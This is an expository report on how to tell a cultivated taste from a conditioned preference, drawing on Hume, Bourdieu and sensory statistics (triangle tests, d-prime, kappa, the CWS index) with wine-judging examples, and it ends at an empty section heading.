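# Telling Cultivated Taste from Conditioned Preference: The Empirical Markers and Their Use on Evaluators Shaped by AI

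## What would separate a cultivated taste from a conditioned one?

A person who at first dislikes olives, string quartets or young red wine may love them some years later, and philosophers, psychologists and sociologists explain the change in very different ways. A *cultivated taste* is a preference that changed because the person learned to perceive and compare features that bear on quality. A *conditioned preference* is one that changed because of exposure, association, reward or prestige, regardless of the quality of the thing liked. The difference matters wherever others rely on a trained judge, as they do at wine competitions and auditions. It now also matters for the people and AI models that grade the work of AI systems, since those systems may have helped form the graders' standards.

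Two hypothetical drinkers, Ines and Robert, both dislike Barolo, a tannic red wine from northern Italy, the first time they taste it. Over the next year, Ines drinks it every fortnight beside other wines from the same grape, some of them badly made, and writes down how they differ. Robert drinks it at dinners with friends he admires, who pour it with some ceremony and mention the price. By the end of the year, both sincerely love it and give it nine out of ten.

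Asking Robert and Ines why they like what they like would not settle much. *Is Aesthetic Experience Possible?*, by the philosopher Sherri Irvin (2014), reviews psychological research on how badly people explain their own preferences. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers in a discount store compared four identical pairs of stockings. Only 12 per cent preferred the pair on the far left, while 40 per cent preferred the pair on the far right. The shoppers credited the knit, weave or sheerness, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Robert may likewise talk about structure and length as fluently as Ines does. Asking for reasons can also change the preference. People whom experimenters asked to explain their choice between posters tended to prefer a comical one to an Impressionist painting, while people who gave no explanation tended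 to prefer the painting. Irvin adds that people often do explain their choices correctly, since they rarely choose between identical things. But she suspects they do this by theorising about what usually matters, not by looking inward. If so, a good explanation is weak evidence about the person who gives it.

### Hume's true judges

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling and not a property of objects, but tried to explain how one person's taste could still be better than another's. He argued that certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce such feelings, and that people differ in how well they detect those qualities.

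His illustration comes from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a highly regarded wine from a large cask. One said it was good except for a slight taste of leather. The other also liked it but noticed a taste of iron. The company laughed at them both until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

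In Hume's story, Sancho's two kinsmen both judged the wine good, but one tasted leather and the other iron. Both were right, since the cask held a key on a leather thong. Scoring them on whether their tasting notes matched would have penalized the two best tasters present. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove to the bystanders. A poem offers no such physical proof, so Hume argues from accepted cases instead. He would show a bad critic a principle the critic already accepts in a plain example, then show that it applies to the case where the critic felt nothing.

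For Hume, a true judge has strong sense and delicate sentiment, improved by practice and comparison and free of prejudice, and the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. He asks, "By what marks are they to be known?", and answers that this is a question of fact, not of sentiment, which suggests that measurement could help answer it. In this report, a *marker* is a measurable feature of someone's judgments that is more likely if their taste is cultivated than if it is conditioned. Most of Hume's qualities suggest one.

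Delicacy suggests *discrimination*, responding differently to things that differ. Hume adds that a palate is tested by a mixture of small ingredients, not by strong flavours. Practice suggests *stability*, giving the same verdict on the same thing when the judge meets it again without recognising it. Hume does not mention repeated tests, but he says that an unpractised judge is confused and hesitant and that experience brings a clear and distinct sentiment, so an unpractised judge's verdicts should be less consistent.

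Hume says that people who have not compared many works admire the most frivolous beauties. Even the crudest painting has some lustre of colour, which will delight someone who has seen nothing else, but the same painting pains someone who knows the best of its kind. Hume also observes that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls, which implies that a good judge should like weak work less with repeated exposure.

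Freedom from prejudice suggests resistance to an *extrinsic cue*, meaning information about an item other than the qualities under judgment, such as a label, a price or an author's name. But Hume also thinks that a critic must take up the point of view that the work supposes, so someone reading an ancient speech has to know whom the orator was addressing. A simple blind test that removes all background information would hide a reader's friendship with the orator, but it would also remove knowledge that helps the reader perceive the speech.

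Good sense keeps prejudice in check and lets the judge see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. It has no marker of its own, but one could test for it as discrimination on a larger scale, by removing part of a work and seeing whether the judge's verdict changes. Irvin reports that Nisbett and Wilson did roughly this with a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Readers rated its emotional impact the same whether or not the experimenters had deleted significant passages, though Irvin acknowledges that the rating scale may have been too coarse to detect a difference.

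The joint verdict suggests *agreement*, the similarity between the independent verdicts of different judges. Hume expected agreement to be incomplete because temperament and the manners of a judge's age and country produce blameless differences. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A cultivated taste can therefore change over a lifetime, so its stability is worth testing only over hours or weeks.

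Hume's account would be circular if the only sign of a true judge were a liking for the right works, because the right works are the ones that true judges like. The five qualities are meant to avoid this, since one can test for most of them without first deciding which works are good. Some circularity remains, because Hume says the best way to detect delicacy is to appeal to models that the consent of nations and ages has established, and a sceptic will ask how those models came by that consent.

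### The rival explanation

Robert's history can be explained without any of Hume's five qualities, by three processes that don't depend on the wine being good. *Evaluative conditioning* is a change in how much people like something because it has been paired with something they already like or dislike, and Robert's Barolo was paired with things he already liked. *Habituation*, the fading of a response with repeated exposure, would explain why the tannin no longer makes him wince. Familiarity may also have made him like the wine more, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*.

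Prestige is another explanation, and the best-known account of it is *Distinction* by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984; first published in French in 1979). He reports surveys that tie museum visits, concert-going and preferences in literature, painting and music closely to education and, after that, to social origin. The recognised ranking of the arts matches a ranking of their audiences, so a preference indicates a person's social position: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." Children who absorb this culture at home forget that they acquired it, and their liking then feels to them like love at first sight. The survey *Taste/Taste Culture* finds an earlier version of the idea in the economist Thorstein Veblen, who held that the honour attached to costly objects sets our standards of beauty even when we are not thinking about cost. On either account, prestige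 can produce a sincere liking, so Robert's sincerity does not rule it out.

Bourdieu's work also gives some support to the idea of cultivated taste. He argues that a painting has meaning only for someone who has learned its code, and that a person without the code "feels lost in a chaos" of sounds or colours. *Classes and Classifications*, an extract from the conclusion of the same book, defines taste as an acquired disposition to differentiate and appreciate, which lets people recognise a thing without knowing the features that define it. Schooling that serves to keep classes apart may therefore still teach pupils to see more, and experts may perceive a difference without being able to put it into words. Asking such experts to sort samples would be a better test than asking them to describe the samples.

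Bourdieu's material also shows why fine perception alone is not enough. He cites the historian Michael Baxandall on the patrons of Filippo Lippi and Piero della Francesca, who looked at pictures with a merchant's eye for quantities and prices and ranked gold and ultramarine highest because they were the most expensive colours. Such a patron might have distinguished grades of blue better than any modern museum visitor. But a test of his eyesight could not show whether he was discriminating quality, because that depends on whether the cost of the pigment bears on the quality of the picture.

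The philosopher of art Matthew Kieran describes the snob as someone who values a thing chiefly because it can raise his social standing. Kieran thinks this vice is common enough to cast doubt on aesthetic claims in general, since we often cannot tell whether snobbery has influenced our own. His remedy is for judges to develop a better character, above all the motive to appreciate a thing for its own sake. An experimenter cannot see that motive, but can hide the name and the price and find out how much of the liking remains. Patridge (2023), in *Aesthetic Snobbery*, counts four kinds of snobbery in the literature. Some leave the snob with false or unjustified verdicts, while others leave him with an unfitting response or the wrong attitude towards his own judgment. A test with hidden labels would catch a false verdict that rests on a name, but it could easily miss someone who judges wine very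 well and is arrogant about it.

### What an origin does not show

Even if Robert came to Barolo through social ambition, he could still be right about it. In *Debunking Taste*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that many stories about where a belief came from are compatible with its being accurate. Such a story discredits a judgment only if it shows that the process behind the judgment had no connection with what would make it correct. Ines's taste has a social origin too, if a friend lent her the books and the money for the bottles.

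Stories of this kind are also easy to tell about either side's taste. Nguyen imagines a lover of classical music who dismisses Nguyen's liking for sludge metal as hipster conformity. Nguyen can answer that the other person likes classical music only because status-conscious parents drilled it into them. If both stories are equally easy to tell, neither is much of an argument.

Nguyen distinguishes attacking someone's claim to expertise ("you're no better than me") from attacking the accuracy of their taste, which means claiming that they like the wrong things. The markers are mainly evidence of expertise. They can show that Ines detects differences that Robert misses and that her verdicts are more consistent than his. They are weaker evidence of whether the features she has learned to prize are worth prizing. The philosopher Barry C. Smith, in *Wine Snobbery or Connoisseurship?*, observes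 that skilled tasters who defend themselves by pointing to their finer discrimination do little to answer the charge of snobbery.

Nguyen suggests that debunking works best against people's exclusions. A populist may fail to talk an opera lover out of opera but still undermine his contempt for dance-pop. A test should therefore include things the judge looks down on. Prestige can produce a conditioned dislike as easily as a conditioned liking, and a test of only admired wines would not reveal the dislike.

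### How a marker counts as evidence

Suppose now that Robert passes some test. How far that should move an observer depends on a comparison of two probabilities: how likely he would be to pass if his taste were cultivated, and how likely if it were conditioned. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the relation in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(marker | cultivated) / P(marker | conditioned)

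The vertical bar means "given that". Only the ratio on the right measures the evidence. If it equals 1, the result changes nothing, however impressive the performance looks.

A marker that nearly every expert shows can be weak evidence of cultivated taste if most people with conditioned preferences show it too. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a wine lover's taste is cultivated, then tests whether the person, with the labels in view, ranks ten well-known wines in much the same order as the critics do. In this invented example, 95 in 100 people with cultivated taste pass, and so do 90 in 100 people with a conditioned preference, because they know the reputations too. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises the probability of cultivated taste from 50 per cent to just over 51. A failure would be more informative, since the ratio is 5/10 and the probability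 falls to 33 per cent.

A marker that most experts lack can still be useful evidence. Suppose an observer serves a poorly made wine every week for two months, and liking for it clearly falls in 40 of 100 people with cultivated taste and 5 of 100 people with a conditioned preference. A clear fall is then 8 times as likely in someone with cultivated taste, so seeing one raises the probability that a person has cultivated taste from 50 to 89 per cent. If only one admirer in ten had cultivated taste to begin with, the same result would raise the probability to about 47 per cent.

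A study of experts alone, however large, can supply only the numerator of the ratio. The denominator has to come from people who have had the same exposure and prestige without the learning, and they are hard to find, because a year of drinking Barolo in any company probably teaches the drinker something. The ratio also depends on how the marker is tested. Agreement between judges from different traditions who cannot see the labels is much stronger evidence than agreement between judges who can see them, which is nearly worthless.

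Hume's favourite evidence has this problem. He says prestige can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but foreigners and posterity see through it, whereas Homer, who pleased at Athens and Rome, still pleases in Paris and London. But conditioning can last as long and travel as far, which weakens this evidence. Schools in Paris and London taught their pupils to admire Homer, and Bourdieu argues that education passes such preferences on. The more schools do this, the closer the ratio falls to 1.

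We also cannot simply multiply the ratios for several markers, because that is valid only when, among people of the same kind, passing one test does not make passing another more likely. Discrimination and stability do not meet this condition, since a taster with a bad cold will do poorly on both.

### Poles, not boxes

Pure cases are rare. Ines enjoys being the person at the table who knows about Nebbiolo, and Robert has learned to tell a corked bottle from a sound one. A person may start as a snob and learn to perceive because snobbery kept him drinking, or may have a cultivated taste in one region's wines and a conditioned one in another's. Irvin reports that experts are less susceptible than others to some irrelevant influences, but she also cites wine research in which knowledgeable tasters favoured the first wine of a series, as novices did, and also the last. The two hypotheses are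 best treated as opposite ends of a scale, and the markers as a way to estimate where a particular taste falls between them.

Conditioning by habit and conditioning by prestige also leave different traces, so the predictions for conditioned taste have two columns. If Robert's liking depends on the label, it should collapse when the label is removed. If he came to like the flavour through habit and good company, his liking will survive a blind tasting and may be perfectly stable, as a child's loyalty to one brand of ketchup can be. The stronger tests for that kind of habit are the response to poor work and agreement between people with different histories.

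| Marker | Cultivated taste | Conditioned by habit or association | Conditioned by prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Tells apart items that differ in features bearing on quality, and likes them to different degrees | Tells the familiar from the unfamiliar, with little ranking inside either group | Weak once names and prices disappear |
| Stability | Similar verdicts when the same item returns unrecognised | Also similar, if the liking has attached itself to the flavour or sound | Verdicts scatter when the judge cannot recognise the item |
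| Agreement | Substantial among independent judges, even of different backgrounds, with some differences of temperament | High among people with the same history, low across histories | High with the labels in view, low without them |
| Resistance to extrinsic cues | High, though knowledge that helps perception may still change the verdict | May be high, because the cue was never the source of the liking | Low: the verdict follows the label |
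| Response to exposure to poor work | Liking stays low or falls as the faults become plain | Liking rises with familiarity, whatever the quality | Liking follows the work's reputation |

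## How can a judge be measured when there is no right answer?

Nobody can look up the correct score for a Barolo, but an experimenter who pours the wine knows which glasses came from the same bottle. That is enough to measure a taster's discrimination and stability and, with a second taster, how closely the two tasters agree. Statistics and sensory science have standard measures for all three, though each measure leaves something out.

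### Telling things apart

The simplest measure of discrimination is the *triangle test*. A taster gets three glasses, two holding the same wine and one holding another, and has to pick the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will still be right one time in three, so the analyst has to allow for guessing:

proportion correct = d + (1 − d) / 3

Here d is the share of trials on which the taster really detects the difference. Someone who is right in 8 trials out of 12 has an estimated d of 0.5. The usual pass mark is 8, because a pure guesser would get 8 or more right in only about 2 per cent of such tests, but 7 or more in about 7 per cent. A taster who really detects the difference on half of all trials would still score below 8 in 37 per cent of tests, so a single failure is weak evidence that someone can't taste the difference.

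A taster can pass because the odd glass is slightly warmer or cloudier than the others, so a pass doesn't show what the taster noticed or whether it matters. It also doesn't show which wine the taster thinks is better.

Another problem arises when the question is whether something is present, such as cork taint, a musty fault in wine. Some people say yes more readily than others. The measure *d-prime*, from signal detection theory, separates a person's sensitivity from this readiness:

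d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of tainted glasses that the taster calls tainted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound glasses that the taster calls tainted. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, in standard deviations, and d-prime is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). Suppose Ines says "tainted" to 84 per cent of the tainted glasses and 16 per cent of the sound ones, while a wine waiter says it to 98 per cent and 50 per cent. If half the glasses are tainted, Ines is right 84 per cent of the time and the waiter 74 per cent. But both have a d-prime of about 2, so they detect the taint equally well, and the waiter is just more inclined to say "tainted".

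D-prime does not measure whether the thing detected bears on quality, and calculating it requires knowing which glasses are tainted. A chemist can determine that for cork taint, but other fields have no equivalent test. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* applies signal detection to health and social care workers. The researchers used the earlier decisions of 33 experienced professionals to determine which scenarios counted as abuse. They acknowledge that some of the 33 might not have been experts, since experience does not guarantee expertise. A d-prime calculated this way measures how well someone agrees with a chosen group of people.

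### Repeating a verdict and agreeing with others

For stability, the usual measure is the *test-retest correlation*, calculated from two sets of scores that one judge gave to the same items:

r = covariance of first and second scores / (SD of first scores × SD of second scores)

A correlation of 1 between a judge's first and second sets of scores means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. If the judge recognises an item, the second score may be only a memory of the first, so the experimenter uses a *blind replicate*, the same item presented two or more times without the judge knowing.

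Experts often judge the same case differently on different occasions. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* gives the example of a physician who classifies a mass on a mammogram as cancerous and later, from the same image, as benign. The paper lists similar findings from forensics, finance, agriculture and other fields. The psychologist James Shanteau has reported that weather forecasters' judgments of the same information on different occasions correlate at about 0.98, and stockbrokers' at about 0.40.

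A high correlation between a judge's repeated scores does not show that the judge's standard stayed the same. If a judge marks every wine exactly five points lower in the afternoon than in the morning, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. The correlation also depends on how much the wines differ in quality. Almost anyone will look stable when half of the wines are obviously spoiled, so two judges' correlations are comparable only if the judges tasted a similar range.

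Agreement between judges who give numerical scores is usually measured by the *intraclass correlation*, which in its simplest form is:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

If several judges score each wine, the variance within items is the scatter of their scores for the same wine. If one judge scores each wine several times, the same formula measures that judge's stability. The formula has several versions, which can give quite different values for the same data. Some count it as disagreement when one judge is harsher than another, while others ignore the difference. Some apply to a single judge and others to the average of a panel, which gives a higher value. If the value for single judges is 0.3, the value for the average of ten such judges is 0.81. A competition could therefore publish a high figure for its panel even though its individual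 judges hardly agree.

Judges who award medals or choose categories need a different measure. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each give gold medals to 10 wines out of 100 and only 2 of those wines are the same, they also agree that 82 wines deserve no gold, so they agree on 84 wines in total. Two people handing out golds at random at that rate would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. The textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* explains that analysts use kappa to measure agreement between raters and between one rater's repeated ratings, with a weighted version for ordered categories. On a medal scale, weighted kappa can treat gold versus silver as a smaller disagreement than gold versus no medal.

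Neither the intraclass correlation nor kappa can show why judges agree. Two critics may agree about a wine because both noticed the same fault or because both read the same magazine.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Stability and agreement tell us more together than separately. Leave aside the fact that some judges mark everything harshly, and the variation in a set of ratings has three sources:

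rating variance = shared taste + private taste + noise

Shared taste is the part that all the judges have in common, because some wines please nearly everyone more than others do. Private taste is one judge's lasting liking for particular wines, beyond what the other judges feel. Noise is whatever changes when the same judge meets the same wine again. Two different judges have only the shared part in common, while one judge on two occasions has both the shared part and the private part:

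agreement = shared / (shared + private + noise)

stability = (shared + private) / (shared + private + noise)

If two typical judges correlate at 0.3 and a typical judge correlates with himself at 0.7, then shared taste accounts for 30 per cent of the variance, private taste for 40 per cent (0.7 minus 0.3) and noise for the remaining 30. Someone who measured only agreement between judges might attribute the other 70 per cent to differences in taste, although almost half of it comes from judges' inconsistency with themselves.

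The split between shared and private taste depends on how the tasting was run. If every judge tastes the wines in the same order and the first wine gains from being first, that advantage will count as shared taste. If both tastings take place on the same afternoon, a mood that lasts through them will count as private taste. The split also cannot show where a taste came from. Private taste includes both Hume's reader, who prefers Ovid at twenty, and the child who insists on one brand of ketchup. Judges may share a taste because they perceive the same quality or because they had the same schooling.

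### The judge as an instrument

No right answer exists for a film review, a mark on an essay or a magistrate's sentence. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that measures expertise in such work without an answer key. They called it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (*CWS*) index, partly after the statistician William Cochran. Their later paper *Who's the Best?* compares the judge to a measuring instrument and treats expertise as a matter of degree, with the best performers counted as the experts.

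Kitchen scales that read 500 grams whatever is on them are perfectly consistent and useless. Scales that read 300 grams and then 700 for the same bag of flour are no better. A good instrument responds differently to different things and similarly to similar things, and Weiss and Shanteau argue that an expert must do the same. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, print the index as:

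CWS = Discrimination / Inconsistency

A judge can easily improve consistency or discrimination at the expense of the other. For example, giving every wine 90 points is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish between the wines. The ratio is meant to reward only judges who do well on both.

The published equation does not mention the number of repeats, because Weiss and Shanteau deliberately left open how to measure the two quantities. With numerical scores, though, Weiss and colleagues use the mean squares from analysis of variance, a standard method of dividing up variation. For k items that a judge scores n times each:

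discrimination = n × sum of (item's mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = sum of (score − that item's mean)² / (k × (n − 1))

The index is an ordinary F-ratio, which tends towards 1 + n × (variance between items / variance of noise), where n is the number of repeats. A judge who tastes each wine six times will therefore usually get a higher index than an equally good judge who tastes each wine three times. Index values are comparable only between judges who had the same items and the same number of repeats.

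### Four judges and four wines

Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) includes a small table that suits the index well. It gives four judges' scores for four wines, and the organisers poured each wine three times as blind replicates. The typical error below, in points, is the square root of a judge's inconsistency. The last column converts the index into an intraclass correlation for a single pour, (CWS − 1) / (CWS − 1 + 3), which removes the effect of the number of pours.

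| Judge | Typical error (points) | CWS index | Intraclass correlation, one pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.47 |
| J2 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 0.62 |
| J3 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| J4 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.09 |

J4 is easily the steadiest judge but hardly separated the wines. J4's average scores for the four wines have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and a typical error of 2.6 points would produce a spread of about 1.5 even if J4 thought all four wines equally good. J2 was much less steady from one pour to the next but has the best index, because J2's average scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points, when noise alone would have produced about 2.5.

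Twelve scores give only weak evidence about a judge. In a test of this size, a judge whose scores were unrelated to the wines would average an index of about 1.3, which is what J4 got, and would exceed 4.1 one time in twenty. Only J2 exceeds 4.1. J1 comes close, and the gap between the two is too small to rank one above the other with any confidence. If the organisers had poured each wine six times and J2 had judged exactly as well, J2's index would have been around 11.

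A ratio also doesn't show the separate values behind it. *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics* (Cao and Stokes, 2010) describes each judge at an American competition by bias, discrimination and variation, so that organisers can see which of the three makes a particular judge disagree with the rest. Bias, the tendency to score everything high or low, has no effect on the CWS index. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank wines, but it matters if a gold medal requires a fixed number of points.

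### How the index has fared in tests

An index that needs no right answers can be tested on problems that have them. Weiss and colleagues asked 20 students to add and multiply pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem stayed on the screen for only three to five seconds, and each student saw every pair twice. The researchers then ranked the students by the index and, separately, by how far their answers were from the correct ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.46. On the easiest additions, one of the best students had an index of 16.8 and one of the worst had 1.2. The index was poor at showing which problems were harder.

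They also tested 12 experienced golfers, who putted at a target from nine starting points between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. They calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the distance to the target or the direction of the putt. Even so, its ranking of the golfers correlated at 0.68 with their accuracy. Both samples are small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.75 for arithmetic, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for golf.

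In the same data, closeness to the group's average answer predicted accuracy better than the index did, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. Agreement works well as a measure when everyone is trying to find the same answer and is reasonably good at it. But Weiss and colleagues point out that people can also agree on poor answers, and in matters of taste, people dispute whether there is a common answer to find.

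The same assumption limits the method in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (Lee, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012), which was developed to avoid asking people the same thing twice. The study gave 70 students eight ranking problems, such as putting American presidents in order of office. Its statistical model assumes that everyone's answers scatter around one shared ordering, and estimates how widely each person's answers scatter. These estimates, made without the correct answers, correlated with the students' actual accuracy at 0.40 to 0.95, depending on the problem. Students' ratings of their own knowledge before the task correlated with accuracy at 0.31 at most. But if we applied the model to wine, a judge with an unusual and perfectly stable private taste would look like someone who knows very little.

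Lee and colleagues object to tests of discrimination and consistency because the tester must know the answers to the discrimination questions and because repeating questions takes a lot of time. The second objection holds, but the first does not apply to the CWS index as Weiss and colleagues calculate it. Their golf analysis required knowing only which putts started from the same place.

In one of the index's better-known applications, Shanteau and others ran simulations of air traffic control. The index fell as the number of aircraft grew, and it kept rising with practice after counts of accidents and other errors had stopped improving. Weiss (2007), in *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, a report to the US Air Force, explains that experts make too few errors for error counts to distinguish between them. The researchers based the index on how long each aircraft took to cross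 the controller's sector. They settled on this measure only during the research, and Weiss and colleagues cite its relation to difficulty and training in its favour, so the index may fit difficulty and training partly because of the choice of measure.

The index has also separated groups that we would expect to differ. Ergonomists who judged workers' risk of arm and hand disorders scored higher on it than ergonomics students and members of other professions who regularly make such judgments. Weiss and colleagues admit that such comparisons are somewhat circular, because the analyst has to assume that the ergonomists are the experts.

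One test went against the index. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in flying scenarios that involved weather. The groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly and had no relationship with flight experience. A defender can reply that flight hours do not guarantee skill at judging weather, and Weiss and colleagues do warn against equating experience with expertise. But if defenders blame every failure on the choice of experts, no comparison between groups could refute the index.

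### Consistent, discriminating and wrong

The main objection to the index, which its inventors concede, is that a high value is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Weiss and colleagues note that someone can be discriminating and consistent and still do the task incorrectly, for example by consistently discriminating an irrelevant feature. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point in *Expertise in Decision Making* about astrologers, who may reason consistently and even eloquently in a way that has no link to performance.

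Robert could easily become such a person. Suppose his friends' Barolo had spent years in new oak barrels, which give wine a smell of vanilla, and he came to connect the smell with those happy evenings. Without realising it, he now scores every red wine by how strongly it smells of vanilla. In a blind tasting of four wines, poured three times each, he gives the least oaky 84, 84 and 85, the next 88, 89 and 88, the third 92, 92 and 93, and the oakiest 96, 95 and 96. His index is 217, while that of J2, the best of Hodgson's four judges, was 5.8.

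A fixed rule does well on the index, even if it is arbitrary, because it is applied the same way each time. Ines has to weigh fruit, acidity, tannin and length against one another, and she will weigh them a little differently each time, while Robert attends to one strong smell. This matters when the judge is automated, meaning a language model that scores the output of other models, because a computer program could apply such a rule without any variation. If the program gave identical scores to identical items, its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite.

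The other measures would not expose Robert either. He would pass a triangle test on oaky and unoaked wines, and his test-retest correlation would be close to 1. If his friends drank the same bottles on the same evenings and picked up the same habit, their intraclass correlation would be high too, and the variance split would count their habit as shared taste.

A drinker conditioned by habit is therefore about as likely to have a high index as one with a cultivated taste, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The index is better at identifying drinkers who rely on a wine's prestige, because they should score almost at random in a blind tasting, where they can't see the label. A low index counts against a cultivated taste only if the wines differed in quality, because a good judge should rate four equally good wines the same.

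To show that Robert is rewarding oak rather than quality, an experimenter would have to vary the two independently, for instance by steeping oak chips in a badly made wine and seeing whether his score goes up. But someone must first decide that the smell of oak is not part of what makes a wine good. Weiss and colleagues accept that choosing the right thing to measure takes knowledge of the field, and they treat that choice as a practical step before the calculation. In matters of taste, people often disagree about that choice.

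The index also requires judgments that a person can repeat. Weiss and colleagues say that some tasks can be done meaningfully only once, and that the index does not address the quality of an actor's performance or an artist's work. An experimenter can pour the same wine three times in a morning without the taster noticing, but a reader would recognise *Rabbit, Run* by the first page even a year later.

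## Do trained senses pick up finer differences?

Robert learned to like the smell of vanilla from a year of Barolo. Ines spent the same year comparing good and bad wines. Experiments on wine and beer drinkers give less evidence than most people would expect that this kind of practice helps people taste things they used to miss. Experiments on musicians give stronger evidence that training sharpens the senses, but research on music also shows that people can hear a difference well and not care about it.

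### The dispute of 1955

*Perceptual learning* is a lasting improvement in what a person can perceive that comes from practice or exposure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) cites the psychologist William James's 1890 claim that a person could learn to tell by taste whether a particular wine came from the upper or lower half of the bottle. The entry counts this as perceptual learning only if the person's perception has changed. A drinker who learned to identify wine from the lower half by the sediment in the glass would have gained useful knowledge, but not a sharper palate.

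In *Perceptual Learning: Differentiation or Enrichment?* (1955), the American psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson asked whether learning enriches "previously meagre sensations" or differentiates "previously vague impressions" (quoted in Walent, 1963, *The effect of exposure conditions*). On the enrichment view, the senses deliver too little information and the mind adds memories and inferences. The Gibsons thought that the stimulus already contains plenty of information and that practice lets people respond to more of it. Eleanor Gibson also objected on logical grounds to explaining this learning by association, because nobody can attach different names to two similar wines without already being able to tell them apart (encyclopedia entry *Gibson, Eleanor Jack*).

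Wine suited the argument because an expert and a beginner can drink the same wine and report very different things. If experience adds memories to a weak sensation, the expert's impression comes to depend more on the expert and less on the wine, whereas if experience teaches people to detect finer differences, the impression matches the wine more closely. The Gibsons wrote that a genuine connoisseur responds to more of the chemical variables in the glass, and can therefore name wines consistently and describe how they differ. But by that test Robert, who scores wines by their vanilla, also has some genuine connoisseurship.

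The American psychologist Leo Postman replied the same year in *Association Theory and Perceptual Learning*. He denied that an association theorist must believe in stored images that alter our sensations. In his account, learning changes which responses go with which stimuli, so a taster who has learned to say "Nebbiolo" to one smell and "Sangiovese" to another has acquired two new responses. He complained that the Gibsons had described the result of practice without explaining how practice produces it.

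In the Gibsons' own experiment, they showed someone a coiled scribble for a few seconds, then went through a pack of cards and asked which ones had exactly the same scribble. Some of the other cards differed only slightly, for example in the number of coils. The experimenters never told participants whether they were right, yet participants made fewer mistakes with each run through the pack, and adults needed only about three runs on average to make no mistakes. This fits the Gibsons' view, since without corrections the experimenters were not teaching participants which response to give.

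Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* reports that exposure to one compound stimulus was enough to reduce the tendency to respond to a similar one in the same way. It attributes this small effect to association and lists other mechanisms that contribute to perceptual learning, such as attention to the features that distinguish similar things.

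Ines may therefore smell more in the glass than she used to, or she may smell what she always did and have better words and categories for it. The Gibsons' theory predicts that she will be better at telling wines apart even when she doesn't have to name or describe them.

### Thresholds and odd glasses

The simplest thing training could change is the *detection threshold*, the weakest concentration of a substance a person can notice. Spence and Wang (2019) review the evidence in *Wine expertise*. Experts and non-experts have similar thresholds for butanol, an alcohol that researchers use as a standard test smell, with no particular relevance to wine. Tempere and colleagues (2011) tested between 100 and 150 experts on ten compounds that do matter in wine, and the experts were more sensitive to only two of them. These were diacetyl, which smells of butter and comes from a second fermentation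 that winemakers use for some white wines, and a mixture of ethylphenols, which a spoilage yeast produces.

Wine courses teach students to look for diacetyl, so the gain may come from practice with that particular smell. *How we learn to like*, a review of how perceptual learning affects liking, reports that people with more wine knowledge have lower thresholds for ethylphenols and diacetyl as faults. But Tempere's experts were no better than other people at detecting cork taint, possibly because sensitivity to it depends more on genes than on training.

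Experts do better when they have to pick one smell out of another. Bende and Nordin (1997) found that professional tasters could detect lemon in a smell of clove at a much lower concentration than other people could, although the tasters' threshold for butanol was no lower. Picking out a smell from a mixture is closer to what tasters do, and Spence and Wang suggest that tests of single compounds may miss much of what tasters have learned.

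Tests on actual wine have been small. In 1966 the psychologist Richard Walk gave triangle tests to four experts and four novices, and only the experts did better than chance over eight trials. He also asked 30 people whether two successive sips of white wine were the same. They did 9 per cent better at the end of 40 trials than at the start, with only 20 trials of training in between.

A more recent study followed members of Oxford University's blind-tasting team through five weeks of training with scented pens instead of wine. Scores rose by an average of 0.63 among the 19 people who trained and fell by 1.25 among 13 who did not. The difference is statistically significant, but two-thirds of it comes from the untrained group getting worse, which training cannot explain. Spence and Wang call these results preliminary.

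Smith (2018), in *Why is wine tasting so hard?*, reports that the French sensory scientist Dominique Valentin and her colleagues in Dijon have repeatedly found novices to be as good as experts at telling samples apart. The novices say beforehand that they are bad at such tests and think afterwards that they did badly. Valentin's explanation is that experts know they can do it and organise what they notice better. So neither a beginner's modesty nor Robert's fluent talk is good evidence of how well the person can taste.

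### Sorting, remembering and describing

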